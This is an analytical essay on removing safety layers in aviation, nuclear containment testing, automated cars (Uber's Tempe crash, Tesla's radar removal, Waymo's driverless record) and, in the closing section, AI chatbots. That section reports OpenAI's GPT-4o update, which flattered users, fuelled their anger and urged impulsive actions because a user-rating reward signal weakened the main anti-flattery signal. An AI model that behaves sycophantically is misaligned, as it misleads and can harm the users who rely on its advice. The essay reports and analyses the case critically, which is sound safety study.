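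At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine airliner has one engine shut down about once in 3,100 eight-hour flights. The chance that the other engine fails within the next three hours is about 1 in 17,000, so both fail about once in 52 million flights.

At a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, one engine shuts down once in 6,250 flights, close to Defense Daily's figure of 6,200, and both engines fail once in 208 million flights. Airlines flew just over 1,000 twin-engine ETOPS flights a day in 2004, and at that rate 208 million flights would take about 570 years.

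The estimate is too high in that it assumes the aircraft is always three hours from an airport. But it also assumes the second engine is no more likely to fail than usual, even though that engine works harder during a diversion.

In 2003, the FAA used an index of the same form, which multiplied the route length, the average distance to a diversion airport and the square of the shutdown rate. If the shutdown rate halves, the product of the two distances can quadruple without changing the index. A working group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and regulators applied the model to larger aircraft and found that a three-engine aircraft with 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would be about as safe as a twin with 0.01. If engine failures are independent, making the engines 20 times as reliable therefore compensates for having two instead of three.

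A four-engine aircraft would need a rate of 0.1, lower than the three-engine aircraft's. In the model, losing any three engines was fatal, so adding a fourth made a fatal loss more likely.

### Fuel, maintenance and fire

These calculations leave out what the FAA considered the biggest threat, a single cause stopping several engines. If 1 shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, then at a shutdown rate of 0.01, both engines would stop this way once in about 6 million flights, 33 times as often as they would fail independently. Halving the shutdown rate would cut the risk of an independent double failure to a quarter, but it would cut the risk from shared causes only by half, even if they still accounted for just 1 shutdown in 1,000.

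The FAA recorded ten multiple-engine failures caused by maintenance errors between 1982 and 2007. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics wrongly fitted the detectors that collect metal chips from the oil. Volcanic ash over Alaska damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. An Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel and landed without power in 1983 because ground staff had loaded too little, and an Air Transat Airbus A330 did the same in 2001 after its crew missed a leak.

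A third or fourth engine would not have prevented any of these events. The old 60-minute rule would not have helped much either, because an airliner cannot glide for an hour without engines.

ETOPS rules are meant to keep one mistake from affecting both engines. Airlines should not schedule the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they need procedures to keep a mechanic from repeating an error and to check the work before the aircraft flies an extended route. The 2007 rule also requires an alert when fuel falls below the amount needed to reach the destination, while there is still enough to divert. However, it exempts existing twin-engine designs approved for up to 180 minutes, so the types that had run out of fuel could keep flying those routes without the alert.

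Fire matters for the same reason. The FAA put the rate of cargo and baggage fires at about one in 10 million flight hours, or one in 1.25 million eight-hour flights. That is about 170 times the rate of independent double engine failure at the 0.01 limit. Not every fire would destroy an aircraft, but a manageable fire could become fatal if the suppression system runs out halfway through a diversion.

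Aircraft with more than two engines can also have fires or lose cabin pressure, but until 2007 they had fewer rules covering these emergencies than twins did. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves. If the aircraft lost cabin pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it would have too little fuel to reach either end of the route at a safe altitude. Operators and manufacturers replied that 35 years of experience showed new rules were unnecessary. The FAA answered that airlines were now flying more polar routes while remote diversion airports were closing. It applied many of the ETOPS rules to passenger aircraft with more than two engines flying more than 180 minutes from an airport, but left out the maintenance programme and exempted cargo flights because it could not justify the cost.

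### Permission that regulators can withdraw

The FAA tracks the engine shutdown rate of each approved type worldwide and can require repairs or withdraw approval. It can also shorten an airline's diversion time or revoke its permission, but it won't revoke permission for a high rate alone, because a single shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. Ten twins flying ten hours a day build up 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below it. The FAA therefore looks for a shared cause or a fault in the airline's programme.

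Regulators used this power in April 2018, after cracks appeared in compressor blades on some of the Boeing 787's Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. If one engine failed, the other would have to run at high power for a long time, which could make its own blades fail. The engines were therefore no longer independent enough for the longer routes, and the FAA cut the permitted diversion time for aircraft with those engines from 330 minutes to 140 before a double failure occurred.

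By 2007, shutdown rates had fallen to 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours or lower, half the level that the FAA had once thought was the best possible. Since 1985, no twin is known to have crashed because its engines failed independently far from an airport. Even 10 million flights without such a crash would put the upper bound on the risk per flight at only about 1 in 3.3 million, so this record cannot confirm an estimate of 1 in 208 million. It is better evidence that engine failures with a shared cause are uncommon, though they still occur. In January 2008, ice in the fuel system starved both engines of a British Airways 777 just before it landed at Heathrow. Everyone survived, but the same loss of power over an ocean could have killed everyone on board.

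### Testing reactor containments less often

Nuclear regulators in the United States kept the reactor containment as a safety layer but reduced how often operators test it. The containment is the sealed structure around a reactor that should hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. To test all of it, operators pump in air and measure how quickly it leaks out. They also run local tests on individual seals and valves.

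American rules once required three leak tests of a reactor's whole containment every ten years. In 1995, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let plants with good results in two consecutive tests wait ten years for the next one. It later allowed individual plants to wait fifteen, and accepted that interval more generally in 2008.

If leaks start at random times, the average leak goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests. That is about 20 months with three tests in ten years, and seven and a half years with one test in fifteen years. With the longer interval, a leak would stay hidden about four and a half times as long on average.

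The NRC's 1995 risk study, NUREG-1493, found that this would hardly affect the public. Local tests catch most leaks, and only about 3 per cent of whole-containment tests had found a failure that local tests missed. A containment leak also does little harm unless the reactor has an accident. Suppose fuel melts once in 50,000 years at a given plant and a large hidden leak is present 0.2 per cent of the time. Raising that share to 0.9 per cent would add about one large release every 7 million years.

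The answer depends on that small share. A later industry analysis counted 217 whole-containment tests without a large leak. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent per test. This is better evidence than a record without accidents, because each test checked directly for leaks. But the tests were done at the shorter intervals, so they are weaker evidence about slow corrosion that has fifteen years to develop.

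Critics have focused on corrosion. In 2009, inspectors at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found a hole rusted through the containment's steel liner, where builders had left a piece of wood in the concrete. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer and industry critic, cited such holes as evidence that regulators underestimated the risk of leaks. The NRC's defenders can reply that a visual inspection found the hole and that thick concrete lay behind it. Both are reasonable readings of a near miss, which at least shows that visual inspections matter more when leak tests are less frequent.

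### From five people in the cockpit to two

Airlines have also reduced their cockpit crews. In the 1950s, a crew could include a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better navigation and radio equipment replaced the navigator and the radio operator, and automatic monitoring of engines and other systems later replaced the flight engineer.

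Pilots' unions in the United States opposed removing the third crew member. In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that safety did not require one on the new generation of airliners. It had a useful comparison in the DC-9 and the Boeing 737, which two-person crews had been flying since the 1960s. Those aircraft flew shorter routes than some of the new ones, but their record came from flying without a third crew member.

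No comparable fleet of large airliners flies with one pilot. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European regulator, EASA, to examine the idea. The more limited version would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other slept. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* explained in February 2023 that long flights could then carry two pilots instead of three or four. At the time, EASA was considering limited use from 2027.

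Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed that version for EASA, using published research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They concluded that it "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as two-pilot flying.

One problem is noticing when the only pilot on duty is ill or asleep. In a 1971 simulation, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and the attendant might miss subtler signs.

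The sleeping pilot is also a slow backup. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and participants in the simulator found it hard to stay out of decisions while they recovered. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

Pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace such checks. They also noted that healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average before needing the toilet, while the planned solo periods lasted up to two and a half.

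Existing rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise while the other flies alone, but fatigue makes the longer solo period riskier. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent of 7,200 pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A pilots' association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. Even so, if such lapses are at all common, airliners' safety record depends partly on the second pilot being awake.

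EASA's conclusion does not prove that flying with one pilot in cruise is dangerous, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, and at least one experiment had few participants. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, goes further than EASA and doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks well enough. It wants automation to support two pilots without replacing either.

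EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" technology and prove it first in normal two-pilot flying. Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor* describes this as an extra regulatory step before any decision on solo cruise. The plan is cautious, but accident rates with two pilots aboard won't show whether one is enough. To find out, airlines would have to log how often the second pilot corrects something the technology missed.

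In September 2026, the FAA said it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citations, smaller jets that it had certified for two pilots, and would rescind existing exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Over 18 years, these jets had about twice the accident rate when flown by one pilot as comparable Citations that the FAA had certified under different rules.

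That comparison is between different aircraft, all flown by one pilot, so it doesn't isolate the value of a second pilot. The FAA also had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard. The stronger reason for its decision may be that people had not followed the conditions. The FAA found incomplete records, training on unsuitable devices and falsified checks. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

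### Do the shared conditions explain the success?

Five conditions recur in these cases: a measured failure rate, a replacement for the lost protection, small steps, reporting, and an authority able to reverse the change.

| Reduction | Failures measured | Replacement | Steps | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins on long routes | Engine shutdowns | Better engines, maintenance and fire protection | 75 to over 240 minutes | Used in 2018 |
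| Fewer containment tests | Leaks in earlier tests | Local tests and inspections | 10, then 15 years | NRC can require more tests |
| Third crew member | Accidents with two-person crews | Automatic monitoring | One person at a time | Hard once cockpits seat two |
| One pilot in cruise | None in airline service | Not yet proven | Technology first | Not yet approved |
| One pilot in Citations | Accidents | Special training and checks | Individual exemptions | Announced in 2026 |

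The reductions might have been safe even without the conditions. Regulators tend to approve changes that already look safe, and jet engines improved for many reasons besides ETOPS. The FAA credits ETOPS with much of the improvement in twin-engine aircraft, but engines on larger aircraft also became much more reliable without the ETOPS maintenance programme.

Not every condition was necessary in every case. The 1985 approvals had no shutdown limit, and the 777 did not need a long service record. The conditions are also not sufficient when they are written down but mostly not put into practice. The Citation exemptions required training and checks, and an authority could end them, but the FAA began its detailed review only in 2024.

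The shuttle's O-rings are a harder case, because NASA also measured damage, reviewed each flight and had managers who could stop the next one. The main difference was that NASA accepted more erosion as flights returned safely, whereas the FAA required fewer engine shutdowns before it let twins fly farther from airports. A limit set in advance can force a decision that people used to good results might otherwise put off.

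Reporting problems and reversing approvals are the safeguards most likely to have improved safety, as the 787 case shows. Small steps limit the harm from a mistaken approval, but only if each step lasts long enough to reveal the mistake. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft has about a 23 per cent chance of going a year without one, so a year on 120-minute routes is a better test of an airline's procedures than of its engines.

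Longer intervals between containment tests weaken this protection. About 95 American reactors would undergo roughly 28 whole-containment tests a year under the old schedule but only six at fifteen-year intervals. With less data, the NRC would find it harder to notice if leaks became more common, so its power to reverse the change would be less useful.

Researchers could measure the effect of the ETOPS maintenance rules more directly, because some airlines fly the same combination of aircraft and engine on short routes without these rules. They could compare engine shutdown rates before and after an airline adopts the rules, using airlines that never adopted them as a control. They would have to allow for flight length, because engines on short routes go through more take-offs per flying hour.

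## Automated cars: fewer sensors and fewer human supervisors

American developers of automated cars have mostly decided for themselves when to remove a sensor or a human supervisor, whereas airlines had to earn each extension of their twin-engine planes' range. When Uber was testing cars in Arizona in early 2018, the state did not review developers' safety plans, and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, only invited developers to publish self-assessments. Uber, Tesla and Waymo each removed protections, based on very different evidence.

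### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, which used eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three protections that Uber had removed or weakened.

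Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's automated cars carried two operators. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made note-taking quicker and gave both jobs to the driver, which also let it put more cars on the road. But the tablet did not replace the passenger's other functions, which were to help watch the road and, by being there, to remind the driver to keep watching.

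Volvo builds the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's cars switched these off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars worked on the same frequencies and would probably misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

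Uber also limited its own system's braking. If avoiding a crash would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software delayed braking for one second. During the delay, the system could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

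Uber wanted to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and it had some reason to. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. Needless hard stops could have caused more rear-end crashes.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Operator looks down |
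| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Label changes to "bicycle"; predicted path stays clear of the car |
| 1.5 | 44 | Label changes to "other"; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Label changes to "bicycle", now directly ahead; one-second delay begins |
| 1 | 43 | Operator looks up |
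| 0.2 | 41 | Delay ends; alert sounds and car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | Operator starts to steer |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but having three types did not help because the failure was in the software they all fed. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

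The one-second delay and Uber's limits on how quickly braking could build up both kept the car from slowing. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 23.

Volvo simulated what its own systems would have done in 20 versions of the woman's path. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles an hour. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the top speed at which its pedestrian braking was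 meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a track and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

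An operator who looks away a third of the time will miss about a third of the failures that need an instant response. A second operator who looked away just as often, but independently of the first, would cut that to about a ninth. Uber had some warning of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it rarely checked video from the cameras facing them. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

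Psychologists call this lapse automation complacency. It gets worse as machines improve, because operators are less likely to notice failures when they are rare. Suppose better software cuts failures tenfold, but the share that the operator misses rises from 5 to 33 per cent. The crash rate falls by only about a third.

Uber resumed testing that December with two operators, Volvo's systems switched on, and cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo when each system's braking command should take priority. The technical conflict was real, but resolving it took only nine months. Uber also ended the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, so its report is weak evidence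 about false alarms at 45 miles an hour.

### Tesla's cars without radar

Tesla has cited a similar conflict between sensors as a reason to use fewer of them. In May 2021, it announced that it was dropping the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). It later dropped ultrasonic sensors too, which measure short distances with sound and help mainly with parking. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras, and in customers' cars a driver still has to watch the road. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that turning the radar off made the cars safer because the software can't determine which sensor is right when radar and cameras disagree.

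Some invented figures show why he might be right. Suppose cameras miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and cause needless braking once in 10,000 miles. Radar misses 1 obstacle in 20 and causes needless braking once in 100 miles, because bridges and signs return echoes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, and their misses are independent, it misses only 1 obstacle in 20,000 but brakes needlessly about once in 100 miles. If it brakes only when both report one, it almost never brakes needlessly but misses about 1 obstacle in 20. A designer who could combine the sensors only in these two ways could reasonably prefer cameras alone.

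Fog changes the result. If the cameras now miss 1 obstacle in 5 and radar still misses 1 in 20, a car with cameras alone misses 20 times as many obstacles as one that brakes for either sensor. More cameras would hardly help, because fog affects them all (a common-cause failure). Software could also give radar more weight when visibility drops, much as Uber and Volvo made priority depend on the circumstances. 凤凰网, relaying a report from the electric-car site Electrek, describes a private message in which Musk wrote that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, though he maintained at the time that no radar on the market was good enough.

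In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, tested a camera-only Tesla Model 3 and restored the top safety award it had suspended after Tesla removed the radar. But these were track tests of emergency braking in good visibility, where radar helps least.

NHTSA has been investigating the conditions that those tests left out. In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility after four reports, including one of a Model Y that killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. At its opening, the analysis covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, 2026).

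The inquiry centres on a safety feature that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA found evidence that it can fail to do either in time. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in some incidents FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla has updated the feature, but that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

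In 2024 Tesla also changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, and NHTSA has asked the company to justify this, according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*. The new warning annoys drivers less but is easier to miss, and the driver is the only backup left when glare or fog obscures the cameras' view.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 NHTSA demanded the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The document's contents are not public, and Playtech rightly warns that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case, so the title is not an admission that removing radar was a mistake.

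The nine crashes don't establish that either, because cars with radar might have crashed in the same places. Tesla could find out more by comparing its crash records from when its cars still used radar with those from the years since. If radar mattered, crashes in fog and glare should have become more common relative to crashes in clear weather, even if better software had reduced both.

### Taking the driver out of the taxi

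Before an automated taxi company removes its safety drivers, it needs to know what share of crashes they prevent. If they prevent two in three, removing them would triple the number of crashes, though better software may offset the increase.

In 2020 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, published a list of every contact its cars had made in about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had made 18 actual contacts, and Waymo's simulations indicated that operators had prevented 29 more by taking over. Without operators, there would have been about 2.6 times as many contacts. Uber could have used a count like this before it cut its crews. Waymo's estimate depends, however, on how well the simulations predicted what other road users would have done.

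Waymo also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The company says it now judges each new version against set criteria before releasing it.

These were all predictions. Direct evidence about driverless cars came only after the drivers were removed, and it accumulated slowly at first. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five metropolitan areas. Waymo expanded in steps, as airlines did under ETOPS, though it largely chose the steps itself.

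A Waymo car can still contact a remote worker for more information when a scene is confusing. Waymo reports that an outside auditor found this arrangement in line with good industry practice. That help was available for all of the 271.3 million miles, so the record can't justify removing it.

### Waymo's crash record

Published comparisons have become more consistent as driverless mileage has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 per cent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives the reduction from the same study as 80 per cent. Human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over that distance, so counting four Waymo crashes instead of three is enough to explain the difference.

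The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the comparison found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. The serious-injury figure is uncertain because it is based on few crashes. At Waymo's current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes in that distance, so 85 per cent fewer means about two, which is compatible with a reduction of anything from about 40 to 98 per cent.

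Waymo has since applied the same methods to all its driverless miles up to June 2026. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95 per cent intervals do not include any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
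| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The largest uncertainties are in the figures for human drivers. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' crashes with any injury are never reported to the police, and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The benchmark is adjusted for where in a city the cars drive but not for the time of day. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver.

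Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles partly answers this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo collaborated on the study and its own researchers wrote the crash comparisons, but anyone can download the crash lists and mileage and repeat the calculations.

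The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo also makes no separate claim about deaths, because 271.3 million miles is slightly less than the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to support one.

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has 48 per cent fewer of them than human drivers would, but this is the smallest reduction for any crash type it lists. The figures don't show how often the Waymo car was in front and how often it was behind.

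This record is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars injure fewer people than ordinary drivers do on the same streets. It doesn't show that removing the safety drivers made no difference, because the comparison is with ordinary drivers. A Waymo with an alert safety driver might have done better still.

### Fewer sensors of the same three types

Waymo has also cut the number of sensors on each car from 40 to 23, mainly to reduce cost. Its fifth-generation car had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth generation, presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo said that better sensors with overlapping views made up for the smaller number.

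Tesla may have lost more protection by removing its single front radar than Waymo did by removing 17 sensors. Glare that blinds 13 cameras would probably have blinded 29, so Waymo's extra cameras added little protection against glare. They would have helped more if a single camera broke or got dirty. Waymo kept lidar and radar, which fail for different reasons. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Waymo has argued that lidar is especially valuable for spotting pedestrians in the dark, where systems with only cameras and radar often fail to protect them.

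Waymo pools crash results from all its hardware, so they can't yet be used to confirm that the smaller set of sensors is as safe. By the formula used earlier for road deaths, Waymo would need 96 injury crashes to estimate the new car's rate to within 20 per cent. At Waymo's present injury-crash rate, that would take about 140 million miles in the new car alone. Waymo could learn sooner by removing the extra sensors' data from the older cars' recordings and checking what the software then fails to detect.

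### Tesla's taxis

Tesla withdrew its supervisors after far fewer taxi miles. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in April 2025 Tesla announced its supervised ride service for employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area had covered more than 1,500 trips and 15,000 miles. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so an ordinary driver has about a 95 per cent chance of covering 15,000 miles without one. Tesla also had a much longer record from customers who use FSD, but those drivers were supposed to step in when the software went wrong.

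Tesla did have one test of FSD with nobody supervising. It told investors that April that FSD had driven new cars from the production line to the factory's parking lots "without human supervision", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. But the route was short and had little of the traffic that a taxi meets.

Tesla's public robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026 Tesla began running some cars without one, while keeping people available remotely. In its questions to Tesla before the launch, NHTSA quoted the company's statement that the employee rides were helping it develop "mission control & remote assistance operations". *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that the taxis speed in school zones, and that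 the agency put the number of vehicles affected at about 1,000.

Tesla has also deployed the Cybercab, a taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. If Tesla later decided it needed safety drivers again, it could put them back in its Model Ys but not in a car with no controls.

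Tesla's taxis have no published crash comparison like Waymo's, and the official records make one difficult. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility inquiry were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same obstacle in federal crash reports. Three more deaths are serious, but without the miles driven and the circumstances, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate or its confidence interval.

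### What each company had measured

The case questions bring out how differently the companies had prepared.

| Layer removed | What it guarded against | Grounds for removing it | Measured without it? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's second operator | Lapses by the driver | Easier note-taking, more cars | No | A tablet, for the notes only |
| Volvo's braking in Uber's cars | Errors by Uber's system | Interference between systems | Only after the crash | Weaker braking by Uber's system |
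| Tesla's radar | Fog, glare and darkness | Conflicts with the cameras | Yes, in good visibility | Camera software and a warning |
| Waymo's safety drivers | Errors by the software | Supervised miles and simulation | In simulation, then on the road | Better software, remote help |
| Some of Waymo's sensors | Blind spots and broken sensors | Cost, better sensors | Not separately | Overlap between three types |
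| Tesla's taxi monitors | Errors by the software | Supervised miles | Briefly, at the factory | Remote help |

Waymo's withdrawal of its drivers is the only one of these removals now supported by a large record of operation without the removed layer. Waymo could not have had that record when it made the decision, and any developer who wants such evidence has to expose the public to some risk to get it. Waymo defends this by citing a RAND modelling study in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the model assumes that the cars are already at least slightly safer, which a developer doesn't yet know.

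A first step can be fairly small and still reveal a serious mistake. Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers is about four injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car three times as dangerous would have about 11, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be only about 1 per cent. A million miles is therefore enough to expose an error that large in the injury rate, after perhaps seven extra injury crashes, but it would give the developer almost no information about deaths. The speed of expansion also matters. A few dozen cars take months to drive a million miles, but 1,000 taxis each covering 100 miles a day would do it in ten days, before investigators had finished with the first crash.

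## Chatbots and AI agents: what developers' reports and incidents show

Waymo took more than three years to go from 1 million driverless miles to 271 million, but a chatbot company can take just a weekend to change what all its users receive. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare fault in an update could reach many people before anyone had measured how often it occurred.

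Developers use several safeguards for a deployed language model. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers check requests and answers, and can block them or pass them to a weaker model. Staff and software monitor accounts for repeated misuse. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser, may also work in a sandbox (an environment closed off from other systems) and may have to ask a person before it acts. Before release, tests and reviews can lead developers not to release a model. Some of these safeguards may share weaknesses, as Dung and Mai found for training methods.

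### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training changes that had each looked useful on its own.

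The changes affected reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's primary reward signal had been limiting flattery. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, though nobody had decided to remove a safeguard.

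Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest kept the old one, and the group seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try each model by hand to catch problems the other tests miss, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' response, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

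The A/B test was a poor backup because, like the new training signal, it relied on users' approval. A model that learns to flatter will probably get good ratings in both training and the test. The testers were a more independent check. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

OpenAI's choice to release the update despite testers' unease was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and about 18 of the 90 good ones. A company that always acted on their unease would then hold back more than two good updates for each bad one. Still, a week of extra tests does little harm compared with giving a bad update to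 hundreds of millions of people.

The testers guarded against faults that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI overruled them based on evidence that users liked the update. That evidence didn't show whether the updated model's advice harmed anyone, and OpenAI added no other check to replace the testers.

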